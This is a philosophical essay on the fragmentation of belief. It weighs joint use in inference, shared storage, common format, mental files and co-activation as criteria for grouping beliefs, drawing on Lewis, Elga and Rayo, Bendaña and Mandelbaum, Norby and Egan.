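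Bjerring and Tang add that with such extreme fragmentation, the theory could not predict even the simplest inferences. Someone might believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot, it has many fountains. We could not say whether she would conclude that Rome has many fountains, because her knowledge of the rule she needs might always be in another fragment.

These objections refute the claim that every missed conclusion marks a boundary between fragments. They weaken the joint-use criterion less, because the chess player does draw many conclusions from the rules and the position together. She sees that her bishop can take a knight and that her king isn't in check. If one such conclusion is enough, the rules and the position share a fragment. But then the test is very easy to pass, since anyone who can bring two beliefs to mind together can usually conclude at least that both are true. If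 the test instead required the player to see everything that follows from the rules and the position, no human would have both in one fragment.

In a comment on Schwarz's 2004 post, a reader imagines two players, Paul, who can look about 30 moves ahead, and Hanna, who can look only three. If the test for sharing a fragment were whether a player could draw conclusions three moves ahead, each player's beliefs about the rules and the position would be in one fragment. If the test required four moves, Hanna's beliefs would be divided and Paul's would not, even if the two differed only in how far they could calculate.

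In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal describe a chess player who sees the whole position and knows a method, minimax, that would eventually settle whether there is a forced checkmate. They estimate that it takes about 133 bits to specify the position and only one bit to say whether there is a forced checkmate. The one-bit answer is much harder to get, because minimax may take far too long. She lacks the time to calculate, and moving her beliefs into a different fragment would not give her more of it.

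A missed conclusion is weaker evidence than a conclusion someone reaches. If a person can reach an answer only by using two beliefs together, reaching it shows that she combined them. If she fails, the beliefs might be in different fragments, or the inference might only have been long. A defender of fragmentation can reduce this uncertainty by testing only short inferences of a kind that the person makes easily elsewhere. Lewis and the man who walked to the gym both failed to make inferences of that kind, so their cases are more convincing examples of fragmentation than the chess player's.

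### Three facts but not eight

In his 2026 post, Schwarz says that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail to combine seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He cites no experiments, and the exact numbers surely vary with the person and the task, but some limit of this kind is familiar from everyday activities such as arranging a meeting.

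Suppose Mira knows which evenings each of her eight friends is free. If someone names any three of them, she can say at once when all three could meet, but with four or more she loses track. She can therefore combine any three of these eight facts, but no more.

Mira can use any three of the eight facts together, but never four or more. Each pair is in six of the 56 usable triples, so a test based only on pairs would put all eight facts in a single fragment. The pairwise relation is even transitive, because every fact combines with every other.

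If a fragment is instead a largest set of facts that she can use together, she has 56 overlapping fragments. A theorist could partition the facts into two groups of three and one of two, but there are 280 ways to do this and no reason to prefer any of them. Each partition would also split up 54 of the 56 triples that she can use together.

The natural reply is that Mira has one fragment and a limited capacity for holding things in mind. If she wrote down which evenings her friends were free, she could find an evening that suited all eight. On this view, the number three measures how much she can work with at a time, not how her information is divided.

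The Princeton resident who uses each pair of Lewis's three beliefs but never all three might have three small fragments, or one fragment and a capacity of two. One could test this by seeing whether she can combine three facts about other things. If she does so easily, a capacity of two can't be the explanation. Mira's limit, by contrast, is the same whichever friends someone names, as we would expect from a limit on capacity.

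This seems right about Mira, but it changes the criterion. A fragment would now be a body of information from which a person can use any small selection together, even if she can't use all of it together, and the theorist would have to say how small. The resident's beliefs form one fragment if the selections contain two beliefs, but not if they contain three.

### Contradictions within and between fragments

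Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that if a fragment contains both a belief and its negation, this triggers revision to remove the contradiction, but that a contradiction between two fragments need not do so. Noticing a contradiction is a kind of joint use, so one might turn their claim into a criterion that two beliefs share a fragment if a conflict between them would lead the person to revise one. But most pairs of beliefs don't conflict, and it is hard to know how someone would react if her beliefs about cellos came to contradict her beliefs about railroads.

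There is also a risk of circularity. Suppose a theorist learns that Lewis held contradictory beliefs for years and infers that the beliefs were in different fragments. She then cites the different fragments to explain why the contradiction lasted so long. If the contradiction is her only evidence for the fragments, she has explained nothing. Nothing could count against her claim that minds remove contradictions within a fragment either, because she would treat any lasting contradiction as one between fragments.

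Bendaña and Mandelbaum can avoid the circle because they define fragments as independently accessible data structures. The claim that people revise contradictions within one of these structures is then separate from the definition and could turn out to be false. Elga and Rayo's rows are consistent by definition, so we learn nothing new about the agent from a row's consistency.

The apparent inconsistency in the preface paradox doesn't alone show that a person has more than one fragment. In Lai's example, Anna, a historian, believes every claim in her book, but she writes in the preface that at least one of them is false. Lai argues that her beliefs can't form a unified system, and remarks that the same preface would be absurd in a book with only two claims, if the author vividly recalled both and the reasons for them. But probability can also explain the difference between the books. If Anna's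 book makes 300 independent claims and she gives each a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.05. One coherent credence function can therefore give a high probability both to each claim and to the statement in the preface. In a book with two claims, the same figures give that statement a probability of only about 0.02.

Frege is a harder case for anyone who uses contradictions to tell fragments apart. Until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902, he didn't realize that an axiom of his mathematical system, Basic Law V, was enough to produce a contradiction by the logic he used with it. A theorist who inferred separate fragments from the contradiction would have to put the axiom and the logic in different fragments, although Frege had used them together many times in his proofs. Joint use would put them in the same fragment, which seems closer to the truth, since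 Frege had not happened to draw the conclusion that would have exposed the problem.

To avoid this circularity, a theorist needs a way to identify fragments that doesn't rely on contradictions. One could teach someone mutually consistent facts about an imaginary town in two rooms and see which ones she recalls and combines in each room. If the facts fell into two groups, one could then teach her pairs of contradictory statements, putting some pairs within one group and splitting others between the two. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's claim predicts that she will tend to correct contradictions within a group and keep those between groups. If both kinds lasted equally well, that would count against the claim.

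Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite evidence from conditioning that could help with the first stage. A dog learns in one place that a bell means food. In another place, an experimenter rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first place, it salivates at the bell again. This effect is called renewal. It also occurs in people, and can survive as many as 160 trials without the reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain it by saying that the later training changed one fragment but not another. The evidence is that the response depends on the place, which an experimenter can establish without first deciding that the dog has contradictory beliefs.

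But the dog may have learned that the bell means food in one place but not in the other. These two facts are consistent, and the dog could keep them in a single store. To find out whether it has one store or two, we would have to know something about how its memory works as well as how it behaves.

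## Common storage or common format

A dog that salivates at a bell in one room but not in another may have two separate memories, or one memory that includes the room. To decide which, a theorist can ask how the mind holds information as well as when it uses it. Grouping information by where the mind stores it is different from grouping it by format, just as sorting an office's papers by drawer is different from sorting them into letters and photographs when a drawer can hold both.

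### Fragments with headings

Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the mind has many data structures and can open each one separately. They developed this theory in opposition to the "web of belief", the idea that a person has a single database in which every belief is connected to every other and all of them guide thought at once. Their claim is about how the mind processes information, however the brain carries out that processing.

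Aronowitz explains that on a view like this, a fragment is created at a particular time by a particular cause. If she saw a chart of pastries in her Portuguese class, she might store the information in a new fragment even though none of it contradicted what she already knew about pastries. A theorist who ascribes fragments only to make sense of conflicting behavior could not say that a new fragment had formed in this case.

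According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, the mind finds a fragment by its heading, which is usually a concept of the place where the person learned the information. Suppose a woman walks into a café, Bar Bert, for the first time. By their Environmental Principle, the mind opens new fragments in new environments, so she now has one headed "Bar Bert". While there, she learns the word "pusillanimous" and comes to believe that cowards are pusillanimous and that the word is a needlessly pretentious synonym for "cowardly". Both beliefs go into the Bar Bert fragment. Later she will recall the word's meaning more quickly if someone has just reminded her of the café, and recalling the word will activate the other things she learned there.

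Their Headings Principle says that when a person sees or hears something, this first triggers a search through the headings of fragments, not their contents. If a friend at another café, Cafe Cat, tells the woman a lot about Bar Bert, this information goes into her Cafe Cat fragment. When someone later mentions Bar Bert, she opens the Bar Bert fragment, even if the Cafe Cat fragment contains more about the bar.

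Headings need not be places. The woman becomes a regular at Bar Bert and learns there that migrating warblers pass through New York in May. If she is busy or distracted, the fact stays in the Bar Bert fragment, but if she cares about seeing warblers, her mind may copy it into a new fragment headed "warbler".

Three more principles apply when there is no suitable heading. Suppose the woman sees some warblers in a familiar park and has no warbler fragment. What she learns may go under something else she has noticed, such as the tree the warblers are sitting in (the Secondary Property Principle). If nothing else stands out, it goes into a fragment she has used very recently (the Recency Principle). Failing that, it goes into her largest fragment, the one with the most links between beliefs (the Size Principle).

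Searches follow a similar order. If the woman is watching birds in the park and wonders when warblers pass through New York, she first searches the fragment that is already active, normally the one for the park. Next she tries a fragment headed "warbler", then one headed "tree" or "New York", and finally her largest fragment. If she never copied the fact out of the Bar Bert fragment, and that fragment isn't her largest, the search will fail, even though she could have answered easily in the café.

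Headings can explain patterns of recall that an access table only records. Jack can recall Beatrice Ogden's apartment number when given her name, but he can't recall her name when given the number. We would expect this if he had a fragment headed "Beatrice Ogden" and none headed "23-H".

The storage view also offers a way to decide how finely to divide a person's situations. Someone drawing up an access table has to choose whether Bar Bert and its garden are one condition or two. For Bendaña and Mandelbaum, the answer depends on whether the woman's mind opened a new fragment when she stepped outside. They suggest that people generally open one for each new room they enter. A visitor to Spain would have separate fragments for Madrid airport and the Sagrada Familia, and would store comparatively little under "Spain" itself. The theorist has to discover these divisions rather than choose them.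 To do so, she needs to know which surroundings the visitor's mind treated as new, and the best evidence may be what the visitor can later recall in each place.

### Copies, mergers and transfers

Once the woman has copied the fact about warblers, she has two tokens of one belief, each in a different fragment. As with Lewis's parallel belief, her fragments form a partition if we count tokens and an overlapping cover if we count types, since the same belief is then in both fragments.

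The difference is greatest for beliefs about oneself. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people have many copies of beliefs such as "I am a good person", perhaps one in every fragment, and that this is partly why these beliefs are so hard to change. Correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. If we counted types, a belief stored in every fragment would share a fragment with every other belief. If the relation also had to be transitive, all of a person's beliefs would then belong to a single fragment.

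If two fragments with inconsistent contents are active at the same time, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect them to merge into a new, consistent fragment. In the process, the mind either deletes the weaker of the conflicting beliefs or sequesters it, moving it to a different fragment and cutting its inferential links. They doubt that people ever erase a belief merely because they no longer have evidence for it. If they are right, the mind usually sequesters the weaker belief rather than deleting it.

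A merger of two fragments therefore reduces the total by one if the losing belief moves into an existing fragment, but leaves the total unchanged if that belief gets a new fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also mention that two fragments might synchronize without merging, so that they agree for now but can diverge later. While they agreed, the person might act exactly as she would after a merger, though she would have one more fragment.

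The theory partly answers the question of how long a fragment lasts. The Bar Bert fragment stays the same fragment when the woman adds the fact about warblers, and an obvious reason is that it keeps its heading. In a merger, two headings lead to one fragment. Since Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe the merged fragment as new, Lewis's street and railroad fragments would both have ended when he put his maps together.

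### Storage and search

All this assumes that we can distinguish two stores from one store that is only partly accessible, a difference Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves don't consider important.

Two imaginary offices answer questions by post. One keeps its letters in two cabinets, and its clerk may open only one cabinet at a time. The other keeps all its letters in one cabinet, but each letter has a red or a blue stamp, and the clerk reads only one color at a time. If the letters are divided the same way, the offices will give the same answers. They can also learn the same way if the second clerk stamps each new letter with the color he is currently reading. He can also copy a letter and give the copy the other stamp, move a letter out of its group by restamping it, or merge the groups by stamping everything red, so nobody who wrote to the offices could tell which had two cabinets.

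Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that both offices have two fragments. Their theory concerns how the mind processes information, so it doesn't matter whether the division is made of steel or ink. Similarly, two computer files can be in the same folder even if they are far apart on the disk.

This reply is reasonable for the stamps but less convincing for a third office. This office has one cabinet, no stamps and a clerk who gives up after a minute. He searches only the front half of the cabinet, so half of the database is out of reach. It would be strange to say that this office has two fragments. If he had two minutes, there would be no boundary. If someone put a hundred new letters at the front, a hundred old ones would end up out of reach, although nobody had reorganized anything.

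Some evidence could help distinguish these cases. If the woman in the park fails to remember when the warblers come because her memory search stops too soon, extra time should help her, and mentioning Bar Bert should help no more than any other hint of the same length. If the fact is under a heading she hasn't tried, mentioning Bar Bert should help a great deal and extra time rather little. The test isn't conclusive, because with more time she might also try more headings. All of this evidence concerns what she can recall, how quickly, and with which reminders, and an access table already summarizes evidence of that kind.

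Common storage adds an explanation that access alone doesn't provide. Jack's access table doesn't show what he will be able to recall next month, but the principles about headings predict it from where he learns things and what he cares about. They also predict how far a correction will spread. But as long as we identify stores by their patterns of access, storage doesn't give us an independent way to draw the boundary between fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that this is how to identify databases "at least in part", so whether it can do so depends largely on what else they would use. The person's history is a promising candidate, since we can often find out where someone learned a fact without first testing when she can recall it. If Jack's memories grouped by where he had acquired them, we would have a reason to prefer one access table to another that fitted his answers equally well.

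### A divided store and a limited processor

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that limits on access need not come from any division in a person's beliefs. Its first example is a machine, described by Stalnaker, that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Anyone who read both outputs could work out whether the sum was odd or even, but no single output occurs exactly when the sum is even. Stalnaker then adds an exclusive-or gate, which gives one signal when A and B agree and another when they differ.

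| First number | Second number | Output without the gate | Output with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even, even | Sum is even |
| Even | Odd | Even, odd | Sum is odd |
| Odd | Even | Odd, even | Sum is odd |
| Odd | Odd | Odd, odd | Sum is even |

Stalnaker uses the machine without the gate to illustrate fragmented information. The two items are in separate parts, and nothing combines them. But he also notes that the machine has no access to whether either number is prime, though a single component carries that information. In that case, the machine lacks a component that can do the calculation, rather than a connection between its parts.

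*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defines access as a disposition. A system has access to information, in a given condition and for a given behavior, if it is disposed in that condition to make the behavior depend on the information, producing the behavior if the information is true and not otherwise.

By this definition, adding the gate gives the machine access to whether the sum is even, but removes its access to whether the first number is even. The output "sum is even" occurs both when the first number is even and when it is odd, so no output now depends on whether the first number is even. Component A still registers whether it is, but that information can't affect what the machine does under any condition. As Stalnaker understands fragments, they must guide behavior in at least some situations, so this information isn't in a fragment even though it is in a separate part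 of the machine.

The paper mentions in a note that one could add a switch that let either A or the gate control the output. The new machine would report on the first number with the switch in one position and on the sum with it in the other, while A and B would register the same things as before. So the same two components can belong to machines with different patterns of access, and we can't tell how many fragments a machine has by counting its components. Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid this problem by requiring that fragments be independently accessible, but then access determines what counts as a separate fragment.

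The paper's second machine tests whether one logical formula entails another. It works as follows.

1. Component A receives one formula and component B receives another.
2. Component C receives a signal that carries both formulas.
3. C applies a rule of inference to the first formula, and then to each result.
4. If this produces the second formula within a fixed time, the machine reports that the first entails the second, and then halts.
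5. If the time runs out, the machine halts without reporting anything.

Suppose each application of the rule takes a second and the limit is a second and a half. Given s1 and s2, which are one step apart, the machine reports the entailment, and it does the same for s2 and s3. Given s1 and s3, it needs two seconds, so it halts without reporting the entailment. Bjerring and Tang used this pattern against Elga and Rayo, but here we don't need to posit fragments. With another second, the machine would succeed without any change in how it stored the formulas or the rule.

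The example shows that someone can fail to combine two pieces of information in the same store. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes to explain every case of limited access in this way, including Lewis's failure to draw a simple conclusion from his beliefs about which way the street ran and that the railroad was parallel to it.

A lack of time or attention may well be why he missed the conclusion, but it doesn't explain why Egan's version of Lewis gives one answer about north on the street and a different one on the train, since a slow processor would be slow in both places. One could add that he processes different beliefs in different places, but a limit on search that depends on his surroundings is hard to distinguish from two stores. The paper acknowledges that we can't stipulate how a human mind works, as we can with the machines, and that a full account would need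 evidence about the actual mechanisms.

### Common format

Support for the common-format view comes from cases in which someone can act on information but not report it. Elga and Rayo discuss D.F., a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder in which a person can see but has trouble recognizing or describing what she sees. D.F. was very poor at describing the angle of a slot or showing it with her hand, yet she could post a card through it without error. She also couldn't report how wide a block was, but she opened her finger and thumb to the right width before picking it up.

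Most people have a milder version of this trouble with their shoes. Elga and Rayo ask whether you usually loop the lace around your right thumb when you tie them. Many people have to tie a shoe, or imagine tying one, before they can answer. Elga and Rayo's explanation is that the information is part of a motor memory sequence. Information in different formats can also conflict. To turn right on a bicycle, a rider typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists all do this, but most would tell a beginner to steer right first.

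Elga and Rayo use access tables to represent these cases and don't claim that each format is a fragment. But the cases make that idea appealing, and it may account for some conflicts that are hard to explain on the storage view. Aronowitz points to Augustine, who came to believe that God was immaterial but could not stop picturing God as spread out in space. He noticed the conflict, but it continued. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, the fragments should have merged if both beliefs were active when he noticed it. Aronowitz suggests that the difference between visual and abstract thinking might explain why the conflict lasted.

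Common format is too broad to be a general criterion, though. If beliefs are like sentences, it puts all of a person's sentence-like beliefs in one fragment, including any that contradict each other. The same problem arises if beliefs are like maps. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes an imagined case in which Lewis had one map on which Nassau Street ran east-west and another on which the street and the railroad were parallel. The maps have the same format, but he might still fail to work out from them that the railroad ran east-west.

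The criterion also separates information that people easily use together. Someone who remembers a map of Princeton and reads that the bank is on Nassau Street can walk there. In an example the same paper takes from Rayo, a farmer buys fencing for a square field. She remembers how much one side needs, watches the pile in her cart, and stops when the pile reaches four times that amount. She combines a memory with what she sees, and may never put the rule into words.

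The four possible combinations all occur:

| | The person can readily use both together | The person can't readily do so |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | Two written directions to the same shop | Lewis's two maps |
| Different formats | A remembered map and a sentence about the bank | D.F.'s reach and her report of the slot |

A difference in format matters when the mind has no quick way to translate. Someone who reads the sentence about the bank can find the place on her remembered map, but D.F. could not report the information that guided her hand. Format can help explain why two pieces of information don't combine, but it doesn't make them belong to different fragments. There is also no obvious way to count formats, since a theorist could treat a street map and an aerial photograph as one format or two, and likewise an English sentence and its French translation.

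### Mental files

Some philosophers hold that the mind groups information by the object it is about. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, explains that a mental file is a concept of a particular object, and that a person opens one when she first perceives or thinks about the object and updates it as she learns more. Murez (2019), in *Les fichiers mentaux*, says that files serve to pick out individuals and collect information about them.

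Goodman presents a good argument that this kind of storage matters to inference, using Kent Bach's example of his boyhood friend Dick Holloway. Bach believes that Holloway was in his class at school, and that Holloway said the largest number was infinity twelve. To conclude that someone in his class said this, he must take both beliefs to be about the same boy. If he does so through a third belief, that the boy in his class is the boy who talked about infinity, he must take "the boy in his class" to be the same boy in the third belief as in the first. A further belief about that would raise the same question again. At some point, he must treat the beliefs as being about one person through the way he holds them, without relying on a further belief. For file theorists, he does this by holding the beliefs in one file.

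The argument doesn't show that fragments are files. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* defends a model of belief that includes both, on the grounds that they explain different things. Their contents also differ. The woman's Bar Bert fragment contains beliefs about cowards and warblers because she learned them in that café. A file on Bar Bert would leave these out and include what her friend told her at Cafe Cat about Bar Bert.

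A person can also have two files in one fragment. Aronowitz mentions someone who thinks of Václav Havel both as a politician and as a playwright without realizing that they are the same man. That person could discuss both in one conversation and draw conclusions from the two sets of beliefs together, such as that both men were Czech. Lewis, conversely, had one file in more than one fragment. He knew that there was only one Nassau Street, yet he used different maps of it in different places.

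Files do suggest a better account of how a fragment lasts through change. In Goodman's summary, John Perry compares a file to a card on which a teacher records facts about a student. The teacher might change "has on a red sweater" to "once wore a red sweater", and the file continues because the later entries develop causally from the earlier ones. Likewise, Lewis's street fragment on Tuesday could continue whichever fragment it developed from on Monday. This works less well for mergers, where the result develops from two fragments. P. F. Strawson also pictured the mind as a card index, and in his version a merger means writing a new card with both names on it and throwing the old ones away.

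*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* raises a dilemma for fragments and files, which is that they either explain little or are false. The same dilemma applies to storage. If "in the same store" means only that a person can reach two things on the same occasions, it adds very little to an access table. If it means that the mind files what it learns under the names of places and searches the names before the contents, it explains a great deal, but human memory may not work like that. Bendaña and Mandelbaum accept this risk and call their principles speculative. They suspect that the mind is somewhere between a single web and fully fragmented. The stores in such an intermediate mind might be only partly separate. Whether two beliefs shared a store would then be a matter of degree, and a theorist would again have to decide how much separation was enough.

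## Joint activation in behavior

The co-activation criterion puts two beliefs in the same fragment when they guide behavior on the same occasions. It requires no theory of how the mind stores information. Someone who followed Lewis around Princeton could see that he relied on one pair of beliefs on Nassau Street and another pair on the train, without knowing whether he had two separate stores of information or one store that he searched poorly.

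The criterion also fits what fragments are supposed to explain. F. P. Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, replaces the single map with an atlas and says different pages guide different parts of a person's behavior. To explain why Lewis pointed across the street when someone asked him the way north, we need to know which page he was using, not which others he could have used. Even Norby, who thinks fragments explain nothing, considers joint activation the most charitable way to understand them.

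### Available and in use

Two beliefs are co-activated when a person is actually drawing on both, whereas shared access requires only that she could. Imagine a baker who relies every working morning on her beliefs about yeast and about when the train to her shop leaves. On Sundays she bakes for her family and has no train to catch. She could still say immediately when the weekday train leaves if someone asked, but that belief isn't guiding anything she does. The two beliefs could have the same access profile even though she regularly uses one without the other.

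Let *U(o)* be the set of beliefs that guide behavior on occasion *o*, and let *R(c)* be the information available in condition *c*, as before. If *o* is an occasion on which the agent is in condition *c*, then

*U(o)* ⊆ *R(c)*,

because nobody can act on information she can't draw on. The two sets are hardly ever equal, since people have far more information available than they use. Two beliefs in use on the same occasion therefore share a row of the access table, but two beliefs in the same row may never be in use together.

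Egan's example of the power cut shows why the difference matters. The person walking upstairs would have answered "Yeah, duh" if asked whether the computer needed electricity. Egan calls the mistake a failure to bring information to bear rather than ignorance. An access table could include a row for deciding what to do when the television goes off, but a theorist would have to find out what information people use in that situation to fill it in.

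It is hard to infer from behavior which beliefs are active. When the baker kneads her dough, she acts in a way that would satisfy her desires if Paris were the capital of France, but her belief about Paris isn't guiding her kneading. A better test is whether she would have acted differently without the belief. If she would always have left the house when her neighbor's car started, whatever she believed about trains, her belief about the timetable wasn't guiding her. But a record of what she did isn't enough to apply this test, because it depends on what she would have done without the belief.

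### Active together without being integrated

Suppose the baker's dough takes 90 minutes to rise. She usually starts it at 5:00, leaves the house at 6:30 and catches the 6:40 train. One day she reads a notice that the train now leaves at 6:10. The next morning she leaves at 6:00, but she has started the dough at 5:00 as usual and has to leave it half an hour early. She knew enough to work out that she should start at 4:30. She was acting on both beliefs that morning, the one about the dough as she kept it warm and the one about the train as she watched the clock, but she didn't put them together.

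Her colleague has the same routine and the same beliefs, but he reads the notice and decides to start his dough at 4:30. Until then, the same beliefs had guided both bakers on the same mornings, so the co-activation criterion would have grouped each baker's beliefs in the same way. A record of which beliefs were active together would not have shown that only the colleague would integrate them after reading the notice.

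Beliefs can even guide a single decision together without the person seeing what follows from them. A chess player who misses a checkmate still uses her beliefs about the rules and the position to choose her move. Conversely, people can easily combine some beliefs they never use together. The baker knows that her sister is allergic to walnuts and that one of her loaves contains them. Her sister lives abroad, so the baker has never needed both facts at once, but she would combine them immediately if her sister visited and asked for a slice.

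### What counts as an occasion

Whether the baker's beliefs are co-active depends on how long an occasion lasts. If an occasion is a whole morning, her beliefs about yeast and about the timetable guide her on the same occasions. If it is a single action, they mostly don't, because her beliefs about yeast affect how warm she makes the water, while her beliefs about the timetable affect when she puts on her coat.

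Long occasions give the wrong result for Egan's Ron, whose good chess and bad advice are supposed to come from different fragments. If an occasion lasts an evening, his good and bad beliefs about chess are in the same fragment. Egan concludes that a model has to specify which kinds of behavior each fragment guides, as well as when. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, prefers to divide behavior by episodes of reasoning, on the grounds that Ron's moves and his advice come from different reasoning processes. This separates Ron's two sets of beliefs, and the baker's too, unless she sits down to plan her morning. It also makes co-activation much more like joint use in inference.

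The theorist must also decide how many occasions two beliefs have to share. Suppose the baker uses the beliefs about the yeast and the timetable together on 300 work mornings a year, and uses only the one about the yeast when baking at home on 50 Sundays. The beliefs are in the same fragment if one shared occasion is enough, but not if the occasions must be exactly the same. The baker uses both beliefs on 300 of the 350 mornings that involve either, or about 86 percent, so a cutoff of 80 percent would put them in the same fragment and a cutoff of 90 percent would not.

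### Cues and memory systems

Norby begins the case against fragments by asking what they could be psychologically. They don't seem to be the systems into which psychologists already divide memory, such as the separate systems for knowledge of animals and knowledge of tools that Norby says psychologists widely accept. Whether a person retrieves a particular memory depends on how recently she last retrieved it, how often she has rehearsed it, and whether something around her acts as a cue, and all of these can differ between two memories in the same system.

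In the full version of his octopus example, a woman believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that any creature with eight legs is an arachnid. Because a picture of an octopus might not remind her of spiders, she could go years without noticing the conflict. To explain this with fragments, a theorist would have to put some of her octopus beliefs and some of her spider beliefs in different fragments, even though they all belong to one memory system.

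Norby also considers associative networks, in which activating one item spreads activation to linked items. He rejects them because two beliefs can be closely associated in one respect and not in another, and because the links can be temporary, tied to a context, or stronger in one direction. The woman might go from octopuses to squid when thinking about the sea, but to spiders when counting legs. No group of beliefs in such a network would stay together long enough to be a fragment.

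This is a convincing argument against identifying fragments with these memory systems or with parts of an associative network, but it doesn't rule out every psychological account. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think fragments are organized mainly by where a person learned things, so they would expect a fragment to contain some facts about octopuses and not others.

Cues still cause a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum, because they claim that recalling one thing from a fragment activates the rest. If reminders regularly brought back one of the things a woman had learned at Bar Bert without activating the others, the co-activation criterion would divide her Bar Bert fragment too. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could answer that the fragment was still one data structure, but they would have to give up the claim that recalling one part of it activates the rest.

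### The fragmented belief law

Norby then supposes that fragments are only a way of modeling belief, and asks what such a model could predict. He proposes a "fragmented belief law" on the theorist's behalf. Under this law, if you believe something, you will be disposed to reason and behave as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active.

His objection is that "active" has no meaning here except that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding behavior. Write *D(p, c)* for "the person is disposed in circumstance *c* to behave as if *p* is true". The law and the definition are then:

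- **Law:** if *p* is in fragment *F*, and *F* is active in *c*, then *D(p, c)*.
- **Definition:** *F* is active in *c* if and only if *D(q, c)* for every belief *q* in *F*.

Substituting the definition into the law gives the claim that if *p* is in *F*, and *D(q, c)* for every *q* in *F*, then *D(p, c)*. This is trivially true of any set of beliefs, even one chosen at random, because acting on every belief in the set includes acting on *p*.

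Norby considers two ways to give the law content. A theorist could borrow the psychologists' notion of activation, a particular process in the mind or brain. But psychologists often observe that people activate a piece of knowledge and then don't use it, so the law would be false. Alternatively, the theorist could discover the conditions under which people use their various beliefs and write those into the law. The law would then be informative, but Norby thinks the conditions alone would explain the behavior and we could stop talking about fragments.

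Johnston doubts that this objection is fatal, because a defender of fragments could still fill in the account of activation. She notes that Christopher Cherniak, an early defender, suggested looking to the study of memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum attempt something like this. Their principles use where a person is, what she has noticed and what she opened recently to predict which fragment she will open, and an experimenter can check all of these before seeing how she behaves. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest that a fragment stays dormant unless a search is looking for its heading, and that the search stops once it finds the heading. This claim could turn out to be false, so it isn't trivial. People sometimes activate knowledge without using it, but this doesn't matter much, since a law that holds only most of the time can still be informative.

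But anyone who replies this way abandons the co-activation criterion. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that two active fragments merge if their contents conflict. If being active together made beliefs part of the same fragment, there could never be two active fragments to merge. Their claim about activation is informative because they identify fragments in another way.

### Beliefs that switch on together

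A theorist who takes no position on storage can answer the charge of triviality differently. She can accept that the law is trivial and still maintain that it is not trivial to claim that these particular beliefs form a fragment. Suppose she studies how someone uses ten beliefs in 20 circumstances. A complete list of whether the person used each belief in each circumstance would have 200 entries. If the beliefs form two separate fragments, and exactly one is active in each circumstance, she needs only 30 entries, ten for which fragment each belief is in and 20 for which fragment is active in each circumstance.

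A description of this kind fits at most 2³⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of use, so nearly all of them would refute it. If she saw the person use one belief in a new circumstance, she could also use the description to predict that he would use the other beliefs in that fragment.

This is like Elga and Rayo's defense of access tables. They cite Norby among those who worry that a table could become a mere list. The same defense works for activation only if beliefs switch on and off in groups. If each belief has its own cues, as Norby thinks, the 30-entry description will be wrong in many cases, and the theorist will need most of the 200 entries. The charge of triviality therefore depends on Norby's empirical claim about cues.

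Norby could still reply that we don't need the word "fragment" to describe this pattern, since we could say that whatever the woman learned at Bar Bert guides her when she is there. The chapter *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* reaches a similar conclusion about people whose automatic responses conflict with their stated views. If beliefs are dispositions, it argues, fragmentation merely restates the conflict. If they are stored representations, access explains the conflict and fragmentation adds nothing.

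The best answer to Norby's objection is to find something that the groups predict besides when the woman uses her beliefs. Suppose the beliefs that guided her together also changed together when somebody corrected her, and she tended to notice contradictions within a group but miss those between groups. Then knowing when she used her beliefs would tell us how she learned and reasoned. It would be reasonable to call such groups fragments, and a list of what triggers each belief would leave out this connection. If the groups predicted only when she used her beliefs, the objection would stand.

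### Belief and acceptance

A defender of fragments might settle for what Norby calls the "modest generalization", that if you believe something, you will behave as if it is true in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. In an example he adapts from Stalnaker, someone says to you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you accept the description to keep the conversation moving. During that conversation you behave as though the tooth were gold, even though you don't believe it is.

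On the standard view, someone who believes a claim acts on it across a wide range of circumstances, and this distinguishes belief from acceptance. The modest generalization loses this distinction. Norby allows that a theorist could add a further condition, such as one on how the state is caused, but he thinks this would miss that believing a claim and merely accepting it lead people to behave differently.

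This refutes the modest generalization as an account of belief, but it is a weaker objection to theories that explain behavior by beliefs and desires together. By Elga and Rayo's rule, people try to satisfy their desires given the information available to them. You want to hear about the hat, and you know that correcting your friend would interrupt the story, so you could act exactly as you do while guided by the information that the tooth isn't gold. If your friend offered to bet on the tooth, you would bet against its being gold. Lewis on the train had no reason to play along with a false map, and he would presumably have bet that it was right.

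The example concerns what makes a state a belief in the first place, so it doesn't tell us how to group beliefs. But it does show that a theorist can't just observe what people act as if they believed and then group the results, because she would wrongly put the gold tooth in the same fragment as your real beliefs about the theft. She first has to work out what someone believes, which requires knowing what the person wants.

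### What fragmented models are for

Norby concedes that the standard view offers no explanation of the Magellan case. Egan argues that the same is true of any unified model, which uses a single object, such as one credence function, to explain everything a person does based on her beliefs. On such a model, all her beliefs are "always on".

For example, a high credence that the youngest von Trapp child is called Gretl would explain why Lucille recognizes the name but not why she can't recall it. A low credence would do the reverse, so either way we have to treat one of her responses as something her beliefs don't explain.

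Egan proposes to represent a person's beliefs as a set of pairs. Each pair contains a belief state, such as a credence function, and a specification of the behavior that state guides. The specification is needed because a list of belief states alone would not distinguish Lewis from someone who had the same two belief states but used each where Lewis used the other.

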